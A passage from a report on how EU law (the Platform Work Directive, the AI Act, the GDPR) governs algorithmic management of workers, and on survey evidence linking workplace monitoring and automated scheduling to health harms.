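Data protection authorities enforce the rules on data, transparency and human review, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each country sets its own penalties for breaches of Article 12, and these need only be "effective, dissuasive and proportionate". Countries may also let unions and employers agree on arrangements that differ from Article 12, as long as those arrangements respect workers' overall protection.

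### Who the directive covers

A business counts as a digital labour platform if it provides a service at a customer's request, at least partly at a distance by electronic means, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. The work can be online or physical. The directive excludes short-term rental sites, resale marketplaces for non-professionals and sites that only list people offering services.

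The data protections cover everyone who works through such a platform, including the self-employed. Health and safety rights and consultation rights apply only to people who have an employment relationship or whom the law treats as having one. A genuinely self-employed courier can ask why the app closed her account, but the platform does not owe her an assessment of the twelve-minute delivery time. She may still benefit if employed couriers use the same app and the platform changes the delivery time for everyone.

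Much therefore depends on employment status, which the directive makes easier to establish. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes employment unless the platform proves otherwise. Automated monitoring and decision-making count among those facts, so a platform that uses its app to manage people more tightly is more likely to owe them a safety assessment. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

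The warehouse that directs the picker by headset is almost certainly outside the directive, because it does not match individual workers with customers who request their services. Her temp agency is a harder case because it arguably meets all four conditions. It supplies workers at the warehouse's request, uses an app to do so and considers their scores when filling shifts. A conventional employer that used the same software to manage its own staff would not meet the conditions.

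### Four countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all the others had missed it. Haász (2026) names the four in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans.

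Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline. In November, Bronowicka and Kocher reported in *Employees without Employers* (2026) that Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the states, had seen an "urgent need for action" and had called on the government to present a bill in time.

The delay matters because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Germany passes its law, a courier in Berlin has to rely on existing safety law and the GDPR. The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, but any fines do not go to the workers who went without protection. In 2025, the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers.

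### The AI Act's rules on managing workers

The AI Act puts its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that recruits people, decides on their terms of work, promotion or dismissal, monitors and evaluates their performance or behaviour, or allocates tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits. An AI system that sends the picker to the heavy-goods aisles because of her past speed would be high-risk, but one that calculates the same shortest route for everyone might not be, unless it also monitored her.

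The larger gap is the Act's definition of AI, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so a fixed-rule alert about a slow picker is outside the Act. Stan reports an OECD warning that many other management tools will also fall outside it.

When the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 requires deployers to follow the vendor's instructions and to assign human oversight to people with the training, authority and support to do it. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

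That notice is weaker than consultation. A warehouse could satisfy the notice rule by announcing on Friday that an AI system will rate its pickers from Monday, but it would still breach the duty to consult under the Framework Directive.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to move the start date for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley explains that the delay was mainly because the technical standards were not ready. A vendor that has lawfully sold a product model before the start date can keep selling it without meeting the new rules, provided the design does not materially change. An employer buying software in 2028 should therefore ask when the vendor first sold it.

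The Omnibus also weakened the Act's rule on AI literacy. Employers previously had to "ensure" that staff who use AI understand it well enough. The amended text instead has the Commission and governments "support and facilitate" employers' efforts.

### The ban on emotion recognition at work

Since 2 February 2025, employers have been barred from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines from that month limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A call centre may not use voice analysis to detect anger in its agents, but the ban does not cover software that infers mood from their written messages. Fatigue does not count as an emotion, so a drowsiness alarm in a lorry cab remains lawful.

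In the four European countries the OECD surveyed, 6% of firms use software to monitor the content and tone of conversations, calls or emails, compared with 55% in the United States, according to Stan. The ban probably covers only a small part of this monitoring, because most software that analyzes content does not use biometric data. The Platform Work Directive is stricter and bars platforms from using automated monitoring to process any personal data on emotional or psychological state, including data from text.

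The ban also limits how an employer can assess psychosocial risk. The Commission's guidelines read the safety exception narrowly and give AI that detects burnout or depression at work as an example of a prohibited use. An employer who wants to know whether a target is too high therefore has to ask workers, even if a vendor offers stress-detecting cameras as a quicker way to find out. Asking is also cheaper and can reveal the cause of the stress.

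### Must private employers assess fundamental rights?

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before a high-risk system goes into use, but only from three groups of deployers: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Some writing on occupational health says the Act requires employers in general to assess how AI affects their workers, but the text does not support this.

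A private warehouse is in none of these groups, so it does not have to carry out this assessment for software that rates its pickers. A city council would have to carry one out for the same software, and a private hospital providing a public service probably would too. A bank must carry out the assessment for AI that scores its borrowers, but not for AI that evaluates its clerks. Cooley's overview of the 2026 amendments mentions no change to this rule.

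The vendor of a high-risk system will have to manage health and safety risks in its design, but private employers' duty to assess how the system affects their staff comes from safety law.

### Why a lawful system can still set an unreasonable target

The GDPR has the widest reach of the three laws. It covers almost any software that processes information about identifiable people, whether or not the software is AI or the employer is a platform. The picker's time-stamped confirmations are personal data because the system links them to her. The warehouse needs a legal ground for using them, and it must collect no more than its purpose requires, tell her what it does with them and delete them when it no longer needs them. Her consent is rarely a valid ground, because someone who depends on the next shift cannot freely refuse.

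Article 35 of the GDPR requires employers to carry out a data protection impact assessment before they use data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The employer describes the planned use, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, evaluates the risks and sets out measures to address them. EU regulators treat systematic monitoring and employees' weak bargaining position as signs of high risk, so systems like the picker's will usually need an assessment. The GDPR requires employers to seek workers' views only "where appropriate", but the Platform Work Directive always requires platforms to seek them and to give the finished assessment to workers' representatives.

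Suppose the warehouse does all this well. It records only picking times, deletes them after a month, shows each picker her own data and has a supervisor review every warning. Then it raises the target from 110 picks an hour to 135. A picker's time for each item falls from about 33 seconds to under 27, and she loses the few seconds in which she used to straighten her back. The software collects the same data as before, so the warehouse's data practices can remain lawful while the work gets harder.

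An impact assessment could address stress, since the GDPR's preamble lists physical and non-material damage among the possible results of data processing. But assessors usually take the employer's purpose as given and check whether the data use is proportionate to it. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) similarly argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with data protection rules while imposing unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure. Measuring the team as a whole might take the data outside the GDPR, but every picker would still have to work at the new pace.

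Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the worker can still demand human intervention and contest the result. An automatic dismissal is clearly significant, while a single cancelled shift may not be. One instruction sending a warehouse picker to an aisle is certainly not significant, but hundreds of them set the pace of the picker's day. Article 22 misses the harm that builds up from such instructions because it applies to each decision separately.

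A second Digital Omnibus bill would amend the GDPR, but it was still going through the EU's legislative process as of 1 July, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### What courts and regulators have decided

Employers often argue that a human made the final decision. Uber used this defence when drivers in the United Kingdom and Portugal challenged the closure of their accounts for alleged fraud. An Amsterdam court accepted the defence in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in 2023 because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. The amount may change because Uber can contest the fine in court, but the 2023 judgment already gives employers good reason to record what their reviewers check and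 how often they overrule the software.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly broad view in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on the score when deciding about a contract. By analogy, if the picker's agency simply followed the warehouse's scores when choosing whom to keep, the scoring could fall under Article 22, even if a person at the agency made the final decision.

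In another case, decided under discrimination law, a Bologna court ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders by cutting their access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. The ruling matters for health because a system that treats every absence alike gives people a reason to work while ill.

In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, France, ordered a company to suspend AI tools that it had begun to pilot before its works council had finished the consultation. The company could not avoid the duty to consult by calling the rollout a pilot. For employers, this means that a trial with real workers can count as introducing the system. This was an interim order from a first-instance court, so it carries less weight than an appeal judgment.

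These rulings concern dismissal, scoring, discrimination and consultation. None ordered a company to lower a target because it was making people ill.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission plans to address conventional workplaces in a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. According to Aloisi and De Stefano, Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible executive vice-president, hoped the Commission would adopt the Act in early December 2026. It was still unpublished on 1 December.

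After publication, Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to agree on a text. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and national laws were due five years later. If the new act is also a directive and takes as long, employers will not have to follow it until about the end of 2031.

Trade unions want binding rules, though not all of them make software their first priority. EFBWW, the European federation of building and woodworkers' unions, organised an 800-person rally in Brussels with the federations for transport workers and for food, agriculture and tourism workers. That day, EFBWW called for limits on subcontracting, regulation of labour intermediaries and stronger inspections. The three federations will judge the act by whether it contains a binding initiative on subcontracting and intermediaries. Such an initiative could matter to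 the picker as much as a chapter on algorithms, because her insecurity comes partly from working at the warehouse through an agency.

The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano focus on the software. They want employers to assess risks to health, equality, autonomy and collective rights before introducing a system and for as long as they use it, and to suspend systems that prove harmful. They would keep employers responsible for software they buy and hold vendors accountable for flaws. They would also let unions bargain over a system's design, instead of only hearing about it shortly before installation. They cite an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU companies said they already use AI or algorithmic management.

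The EuroCommerce signatories prefer better enforcement to new legislation on psychosocial risk. The same view could reasonably be applied to software, because an employer may soon have to produce a safety assessment, a data protection assessment and AI Act records for one system. But a good new law would let one well-made assessment serve several purposes. Better enforcement of the AI Act also cannot help a worker whose target comes from a fixed rule, and enforcing the GDPR better will seldom lower that target.

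| Law | Systems covered | What the deployer must do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Automated monitoring and decision-making by digital labour platforms, with or without AI | Assess accident, psychosocial and ergonomic risks; avoid undue pressure; consult workers; leave account closures to humans | Excludes conventional employers; gives the self-employed no safety rights; only four countries met the deadline |
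| AI Act, high-risk rules | AI that recruits, evaluates or monitors workers, decides on their terms, or allocates tasks by behaviour or traits | Provide trained oversight, monitor the system, keep logs and notify workers, from 2 December 2027 | Excludes fixed-rule software; does not require most private employers to assess fundamental rights |
| AI Act, emotion-recognition ban | AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data | Not use it, except for medical or safety reasons | Does not cover analysis of written text |
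| GDPR | Almost any software that processes workers' personal data | Justify and limit data use; assess high-risk uses beforehand; restrict fully automated decisions | Regulates the data behind a target more than the target itself |
| Quality Jobs Act | Expected to include algorithmic management in conventional workplaces | Nothing yet | Unpublished on 1 December 2026 |

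## Measuring exposure and estimating the size of the risk

An employer that owes a risk assessment has to measure separately what the software does to people's work and how those people are coping. A stress questionnaire can show that warehouse pickers are exhausted, but not whether the cause is the headset, the rota or the cold, and a list of the software's functions doesn't show whether anyone is exhausted. Surveys of the wider workforce can then give the employer a rough idea of how much harm to expect.

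### Listing what the system does

The assessor first lists everything that the software records, decides or prompts. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) sorts these functions into five types, which can serve as a checklist. The policy brief uses AIM-WORK, a European Commission survey of workers in all 27 member states. The right-hand column applies the five types to the picker.

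| Type | What it includes | What the assessor would list for the picker |
|---|---|---|
| Time monitoring | Working hours, entry and exit | Start and finish times |
| Physical monitoring | Location, through cameras, sensors or GPS | Her position each time she confirms a shelf |
| Activity monitoring | Keystrokes, screens, calls, emails, internet use | Nothing, as this is mostly an office practice |
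| Algorithmic direction | Shifts, instructions, tasks, pace | The rota, the order of her picks and the target |
| Algorithmic evaluation | Automatic rewards, benchmarking, tasks that depend on ratings | The public ranking and the score that affects her shifts |

Time monitoring is the most common type. Software records the working hours of 37% of EU workers, while cameras monitor 14%.

For each entry, the assessor records not only a yes or no but also how often the software checks or instructs people, how much notice they get of changes, and what happens to someone who falls short. These details matter because two warehouses may both track picking speed, but if one reviews a weekly team average and the other alerts a supervisor after thirty slow minutes, their workers are under very different pressure. The system's logs often contain much of this information, such as the number of alerts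 per shift or the seconds between tasks.

### Asking workers about their exposure

Logs don't record what workers notice or what they believe a low score can do to them. One way to ask workers is the Algorithmic Management Questionnaire (AMQ), whose 20 items cover monitoring, goal setting, scheduling, performance rating and pay. Parent-Rocheleau and colleagues introduced it in *Creation of the algorithmic management questionnaire* and tested it on three samples totalling 1,332 gig workers. Bowdler and colleagues point out that its questions on pay may be less relevant in conventional workplaces, and that it still needs translation and further testing across countries and sectors.

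Röttgen (2025) presents a shorter questionnaire, COMAMA, and reports tests on about 1,000 people in Germany, including platform workers and conventional employees. COMAMA's 11 items cover directing, scheduling, monitoring and feedback. Workers rate, for example, how far software makes "specifications about when I take breaks", whether someone or something constantly assesses data on how they work, and whether an app gives them feedback on their speed or friendliness. Answers run from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("yes, exactly"). The wording is deliberately neutral, so workers should give similar answers whether they like or hate the system.

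To validate a questionnaire, researchers check that its items fit together, that it agrees with similar measures and that it separates groups that ought to differ. COMAMA did reasonably well on these checks. People doing small online tasks for a platform averaged 2.57, against 1.79 for a mixed group of employees. COMAMA scores correlated at 0.71 with AMQ scores, so the two questionnaires overlap heavily but are not interchangeable. However, that correlation comes from 100 warehouse workers who averaged only 1.74 on COMAMA, so it is weak evidence about workplaces with heavy algorithmic management.

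Among 297 platform, warehouse and delivery workers, the monitoring score had a correlation of 0.33 with irritation, a measure of work-related strain, while the overall score had a correlation of 0.24. These results don't really support Röttgen's expectation that the overall score captures something the separate functions miss. An assessor who reports only the overall score could overlook the function that most needs attention.

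Some workers will not know the answers, as Holubová's survey showed. The assessor should record this, because not knowing how a score works can itself be stressful.

### Measuring pace, control and health

An assessor can measure working conditions and health with an established survey such as the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire (COPSOQ). Danish researchers developed it for workplaces of all kinds, and it covers demands, influence, support, insecurity and symptoms of stress. Its questions include "Do you have to work very fast?" for pace and "Can you influence the amount of work assigned to you?" for influence.

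Assessors usually convert questionnaire answers to a scale from 0 to 100. If a picker answers three questions on pace with "always", "often" and "often", she scores 100, 75 and 75, an average of 83. A high score is bad on questions about pace but good on questions about influence. No score marks where a job becomes unsafe, so the assessor has to compare a team's scores with those of other teams, national averages or the same team's scores from before the software arrived.

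COPSOQ's standard questions do not cover management software, but an assessor who adds COMAMA or the AMQ can see whether the teams under the most software control also report the fastest pace or the worst health. The assessor should report results only for groups large enough to keep individuals anonymous, or workers will answer cautiously. Bowdler and colleagues note that no universally accepted method yet exists for assessing these risks inside a company, so the assessor should record which questions they used and why.

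### What 27,242 European workers reported

*The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026) estimates the health risk across the wider workforce. It uses data from OSH Pulse, a telephone survey of workers in the EU, Norway and Iceland that EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, commissioned in spring 2022.

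Interviewers asked respondents whether their organisation used digital devices to monitor their work and behaviour, allocate tasks or working time automatically, or have third parties rate their performance. About 53% reported at least one of these uses, and 8% reported all three. Interviewers also asked about health problems in the past 12 months that work had caused or made worse.

Müller and colleagues then calculated how the odds of each problem changed with each added function. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups. They adjusted for age, gender, education, contract, full-time work, country and sector, as well as five work stressors: overload, abuse from customers, bullying, poor cooperation and lack of autonomy.

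| Health problem | Workers reporting it | Odds ratio per added function (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio for monitoring, allowing for the other two functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, depression or anxiety | 28.3% | 1.06 (1.03–1.09) | 1.11 |
| Bone, joint or muscle problems | 29.7% | 1.08 (1.05–1.11) | 1.09 |
| Headaches or eyestrain | 36.0% | 1.11 (1.08–1.15) | 1.09 |
| Overall fatigue | 38.2% | 1.06 (1.03–1.09) | 1.12 |
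| Accidents or injuries | 5.4% | 1.07 (1.01–1.13) | 1.14 |

The associations are consistent but small. Workers had 6% higher odds of stress, depression or anxiety for each added algorithmic management function, compared with 85% for each added work stressor. Monitoring was the only function with a statistically significant link to all five problems. Task allocation and third-party ratings were significantly linked only to headaches or eyestrain and to bone, joint or muscle problems.

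The result for headaches and eyestrain is doubtful because the analysis did not adjust for time at a screen. People who work at a computer all day are more likely both to have software monitoring them and to have sore eyes. The accident result is also fragile because it was significant only in Greece and Sweden when Müller and colleagues let the association vary by country.

The questions about exposure were broad, too. A manager who checks a shared spreadsheet is using a digital device to monitor work, and a customer's star rating counts even if no program acts on it. The figures therefore mix automated management with ordinary digital supervision. They also combine weekly reports with minute-by-minute alerts, so a system as intensive as the picker's could be more harmful than the average suggests.

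### What an odds ratio of 1.06 means in practice

An odds ratio of 1.06 does not mean an increase of six percentage points. Converting it into a percentage requires a starting rate, such as the 28.3% of all respondents who reported stress, depression or anxiety. Their odds are 0.283 divided by 0.717, or 0.3947. With one added function:

$$\text{new odds} = 0.3947 \times 1.06 = 0.4184$$

$$\text{new rate} = \frac{0.4184}{1 + 0.4184} \approx 29.5\%$$

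Each function multiplies the odds by 1.06, so three multiply them by about 1.19, which gives a rate of about 32%. In a workforce of 1,000, roughly 320 people would report the problem instead of 283. Across the confidence interval, the rate would range from about 30% to 34%.

This illustrative calculation assumes that the functions cause the difference and that each one has the same effect. The starting rate also includes people who already work under these functions, so the rate for people with none of them is probably lower. A lower starting rate would hardly change the size of the increase. From 25%, three functions would raise the rate by 3.4 percentage points, to 28.4%.

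In a team of 30, an increase of this size amounts to about one extra person with stress, depression or anxiety. A manager could easily miss it, so a lack of visible problems in a small team is weak evidence that a system is safe.

### Why another analysis of the same survey gives larger figures

Bowdler and colleagues give much larger figures from the same survey, with 21% more psychosocial risk and 16.5% more health issues for each one-unit increase in algorithmic management. They cite Pesole (2023), in *Surveillance and Monitoring of Remote Workers*, a report for EU-OSHA, but misstate the results as percentages. Pesole found increases of 0.210 and 0.165 points on two scales.

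Pesole's risk scale counts how many of six hazards a worker reported, and the average is 1.37. The health scale counts how many of seven kinds of health problem a worker reported, and the average is 1.67. Each additional surveillance or management practice was associated with about 21 more reported hazards and 17 more health problems per 100 workers. These differences are about 15% and 10% of the averages.

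Pesole's estimate is still larger when both are put on the same scale. Applying Müller and colleagues' five odds ratios to the survey's overall rates gives about seven extra health problems per 100 workers for each added function, less than half of Pesole's 17.

Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Müller and colleagues adjusted for work stressors, country, sector and gender, while Pesole's health analysis did not. Pesole's health scale also includes infectious diseases and unspecified "other" problems, which Müller and colleagues left out.

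Pesole also used a broader exposure scale, from 0 to 6, which includes whether digital technology sets the pace of work and whether it has increased surveillance. These answers partly describe how the work feels, so people under pressure may be more likely to say yes. The pace question also overlaps with time pressure, one of the hazards Pesole was trying to explain. On this broader definition, 78% of workers were under some form of digital management or surveillance, compared with 53% in Müller and colleagues' analysis.

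An employer should therefore not copy 21% into a risk assessment. Bowdler and colleagues also cite a survey of 5,141 Nordic workers in which intensive algorithmic management was associated with nearly double the stress levels. The survey result compares heavy use with none, so it does not necessarily conflict with a small increase per function.

Pesole concludes that preventive measures reduce the harm from surveillance. Workers whose employers consulted them about stress did report fewer hazards and health problems. But Pesole did not test whether consultation weakened the link between surveillance and health, and that link barely changed when the analysis included preventive measures. Employers who consult their workers may simply run better workplaces in other ways.

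### Differences between functions and countries

In Eurofound's 2024 survey, employees under algorithmic management generally had higher job strain, in the broad sense of demands exceeding resources. The link was strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and weakest for task allocation.

In jobs that were already strained, monitoring was associated with more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement. These outcomes were worse than the separate effects of strain and monitoring would predict when added together. For example, if strain alone added 10 points to an exhaustion score and monitoring alone added 2, workers with both might score 14 points higher instead of 12. Eurofound describes the extra effect as small.

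Employees with automated schedules were more likely to have strained jobs, but among people in such jobs, automated scheduling seemed to reduce the effects of strain slightly, though this effect was only marginally significant. Task allocation made no difference.

AIM-WORK also produced some neutral results. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues used its 70,316 responses to group workers by the combination of monitoring and management functions they work under. About 7% have software that both tracks their location and directs their work, mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics. This group, which the picker most resembles, reported more stress and less autonomy and flexibility. So did the 2% who work under every main type of monitoring and management except, in some cases, simple time recording. But another 9%, many in finance and insurance, have software that monitors their computer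 activity and evaluates their performance, and they did not seem to have significantly worse working conditions.

This seems at odds with the findings on monitoring by Eurofound and by Müller and colleagues. But Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues looked at combinations of functions and at working conditions, not at how monitoring alone relates to health. Office workers may also have enough control over their work to cope better with monitoring, though the survey cannot confirm this.

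Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used AIM-WORK to compare individual practices. Overall, algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more stress. It was most strongly linked to lost discretion and harder work where software controlled how people did their tasks and how fast. Results tended to be worse for workers exposed to several practices. An assessor should therefore ask directly whether people can take their breaks, and assess the practices together as well as one by one.

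*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), another AIM-WORK paper, finds the negative results almost entirely in central and eastern member states, with generally neutral results in western countries. The paper argues that labour market institutions explain the difference. Strong unions and consultation rights could plausibly do so, but the countries also differ in their industries and in how firms use the software.

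Müller and colleagues, by contrast, consider their results broadly consistent across countries, except those on accidents, but their evidence for this is limited. For four of the five health problems, the model that let the association vary by country failed to converge, so it produced no stable estimate. They take this as a sign that countries differ little, but such failures can have other causes.

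### Could something else explain the results?

These surveys each collected answers at a single point in time, so they can show that workers under algorithmic management report worse conditions on average, but not that the software made conditions worse.

Firms that buy the software may already have differed from firms that don't. For example, a warehouse that is short of staff and behind on orders might install a system to speed up picking. A survey a month later would find exhausted pickers working under the system, even though they were exhausted before it arrived. Müller and colleagues adjusted for sector to reduce this problem, but one of their ten sectors combines shops, transport, logistics, hotels and restaurants, and they did not adjust for occupation or firm size.

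Workers reported both their exposure and their health, which can exaggerate the link between the two. Someone who feels low may notice monitoring more and also describe their health more negatively. But self-reports can also hide a real effect. If people do not realise that software sets their shifts, the survey counts them as unexposed, making the exposed and unexposed groups look more alike.

Müller and colleagues think poor health is unlikely to lead people to report more algorithmic management. That seems right for a rota program that covers a whole site, but it is less certain for monitoring, because a manager may start to watch someone slowed down by illness.

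Adjusting for overload and lack of autonomy could also hide harm. If software makes people ill by overloading them, an analysis that compares only workers with the same level of overload leaves out that part of the effect.

Suppose half of the overloaded pickers in a warehouse are exhausted, compared with 20% of the others. New software raises the share of pickers who are overloaded from 40% to 60%, which raises the share who are exhausted from 32% to 38%. If an analyst compares overloaded pickers only with other overloaded pickers, and the rest only with the rest, the software will appear to have no effect, because the exhaustion rate within each group has not changed.

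The odds ratios of 1.06 to 1.11 may therefore understate the full effect. Leaving out the adjustment would not solve the problem, because some of the overload may come from staff shortages that predate the software. For the same reason, Pesole's larger figure is not a reliable estimate of total harm.

There is some evidence that algorithmic management harms workers partly by reducing their control. Ma, Chen and Jing (2026), in *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health*, surveyed 338 employees in China. Those who felt more heavily managed by algorithms had lower well-being. Frustrated autonomy and fear of replacement by AI statistically accounted for part of this link. Röttgen similarly found that more heavily managed workers had a faster pace of work and less autonomy, but a link between algorithmic management and irritation remained after allowing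 for both. These studies cannot show which came first, since exhausted people may also come to feel that they have less control.

Röttgen calls for studies that follow workers over time, as do Bowdler and colleagues. Experiments on monitoring can test cause and effect more directly. An employer can also get better evidence about its own system by introducing it in stages, after consulting workers. It could survey two similar warehouses in February, install the system in one in March and survey both again in June. If average exhaustion rose from 40 to 52 points at the warehouse with the system and from 41 to 44 at the other, the system probably added about nine points. This assumes that the two sites would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so the employer should note other events that could affect the scores, such as a rush of orders or a new manager.

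## Automated scheduling and unpredictable hours

Researchers have already studied work schedules using before-and-after comparisons like the one between the two warehouses. They have compared stores where a clothing retailer changed its scheduling with its other stores, and several US cities that passed scheduling laws with similar cities that did not. Most of this evidence comes from American shops and restaurants.

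### From a sales forecast to a shift

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how a large retailer typically builds a rota. To plan week 20, the finance department starts with the store's sales or customer numbers from week 20 of the previous year. A program adjusts the figure for business trends and the weather, and a formula converts expected sales into hours of labour. The scheduling software gives those hours to full-time staff first, then divides the rest among part-timers according to when they have said they can work. Part-timers usually offer more time than the store needs, so the software spreads a few hours over many people.

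In its simplest form, the calculation for part-timers is:

$$H_{\text{part-time}} = \frac{F}{p} - H_{\text{full-time}}$$

Here *F* is forecast sales, *p* is the sales the company expects per hour of labour, and *H* is hours. Suppose a store expects sales of $50,000 and plans on $125 of sales per hour of labour. It needs 400 hours, of which full-timers work 160 and part-timers 240. If the forecast drops by 10%, the store needs only 360 hours. The full-timers keep their 160, so the part-timers lose 40 hours, or nearly 17% of their total.

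Companies also pressure managers to stay within these hours. A manager at the clothing retailer Gap told Williams and colleagues that when a store went over its budget, the whole district got an email with that store highlighted in red.

A manager in this position benefits from deciding late, because a forecast for three days ahead is usually more accurate than one for two weeks ahead. On-call shifts postpone the decision further, because staff keep the time free and the store pays them only if it needs them. If sales are poor early in the week, the manager can get back within budget by cancelling later shifts. Thin staffing can also produce "clopenings", in which someone closes the store at night and opens it the next morning. A scheduling program without a minimum rest period may fill the two shifts independently.

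Suppose one of the part-timers earns $16 an hour. On Tuesday, head office lowers the midweek forecast and moves a promotion to Saturday.

| Day | Original rota | After Tuesday's change | Paid hours, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10:00–16:00 | Already worked | 6 → 6 |
| Wednesday | 10:00–16:00 | Cancelled the evening before | 6 → 0 |
| Thursday | On call, 12:00–16:00 | Not called in | 0 → 0 |
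| Friday | 12:00–18:00 | 16:00–22:00, closing | 6 → 6 |
| Saturday | 10:00–16:00 | 7:00–13:00, opening | 6 → 6 |
| Total | | | 24 hours, $384 → 18 hours, $288 |

She loses a quarter of her pay. She has also kept Thursday afternoon free for nothing, and has nine hours on Friday night to get home, sleep and come back. If she had booked childcare for Wednesday, she may still have to pay for it.

### Separating the software from the staffing policy

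A manager with a spreadsheet and the same hours budget could have made all these changes. At Gap, changes in customer numbers explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours. Store managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which changed deliveries and promotions at short notice. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another had four days to add 100 to 150 hours of work before a visit by company leaders. Better forecasts of customer demand would not have prevented either problem.

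The software made some things worse. Managers could not easily copy a good rota into the next week, and the program ignored differences in skill. Williams and colleagues explain that such programs also leave out the hidden harms of unstable schedules, including poor customer service.

Scheduling software can also enforce a better policy. When Gap abolished on-call shifts, it changed the program so that managers could no longer enter them, and the practice stopped at once. Giving workers two weeks' notice of their schedules depended on the managers and took longer to establish.

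An assessor can ask whether the hazard would remain if someone wrote the rota by hand under the same budget. If it would, the employer needs to change the budget or the way it plans promotions. If the hazard comes from a missing rest rule or a program that cannot repeat shifts, the employer needs to change the settings or the product.

### What the Shift Project found

The sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett run the Shift Project, which surveys hourly workers at large US service companies. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025, 59% of these workers regularly got less than two weeks' notice of their schedules. In the month before they were surveyed, 26% had worked on call, 42% had worked a "clopening" (a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next day) and 15% had had a shift cancelled.

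The project's main health study, *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* (Schneider and Harknett, 2018), covers 27,792 retail and food workers at 80 companies and adjusts for factors including pay, usual hours, length of service and family circumstances. Among workers who recently had a shift cancelled at short notice, 65% reported more than a little psychological distress, compared with less than half of the others. About 35% of workers with few unstable scheduling practices slept well, compared with 15% of those with five or more.

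Workers with three to six days' notice were 4.5 percentage points less likely to report distress than those with two days or less. The model predicted a drop of only 2 points from a $4 rise in hourly pay. Distress was no lower with more than two weeks' notice than with one to two weeks, so the first week of notice may matter most for distress.

Conflict between work and private life statistically accounted for 76% of the link between unstable schedules and distress, and money problems accounted for 42%. The figures add up to more than 100% because the two problems overlap. The 76% is probably too high, since one of the survey questions used to measure conflict was whether the respondent's schedule causes "extra stress", which is close to distress itself.

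Schneider and Harknett surveyed people only once, so they could not rule out that managers give worse shifts to workers who are already struggling. They also recruited through Facebook advertisements, which might attract people with complaints. When they varied the advertisements' wording and compared the results, they found no sign of serious bias. Their findings also held when they compared workers within the same company.

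*Losing sleep over work scheduling?* (Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe, 2020), a later Shift Project study of more than 16,000 workers, linked unstable schedules to trouble falling asleep, waking in the night and waking up tired. Unstable schedules may also harm families. *Precarious Work Schedules And Population Health* (Harknett and Schneider, 2020) reports that parents with unstable schedules had more complicated and informal childcare, and that their young children had more behavioural problems.

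### The experiment at Gap

Williams and colleagues tested whether Gap could offer steadier schedules without losing money. From November 2015 to August 2016, they compared 19 stores that adopted a package of changes with nine that did not. They assigned 25 of the stores at random, and the other three, which had piloted the package, stayed in the treatment group.

Managers in the treatment stores tried to standardise shift times, give people the same shifts each week and offer a core group at least 20 hours. Staff could swap shifts through an app, and 13 stores that seemed understaffed got extra staffing hours. All 28 stores, including the comparison group, had already introduced two weeks' notice of schedules and ended on-call shifts, so the experiment measured only the added effect of the other changes.

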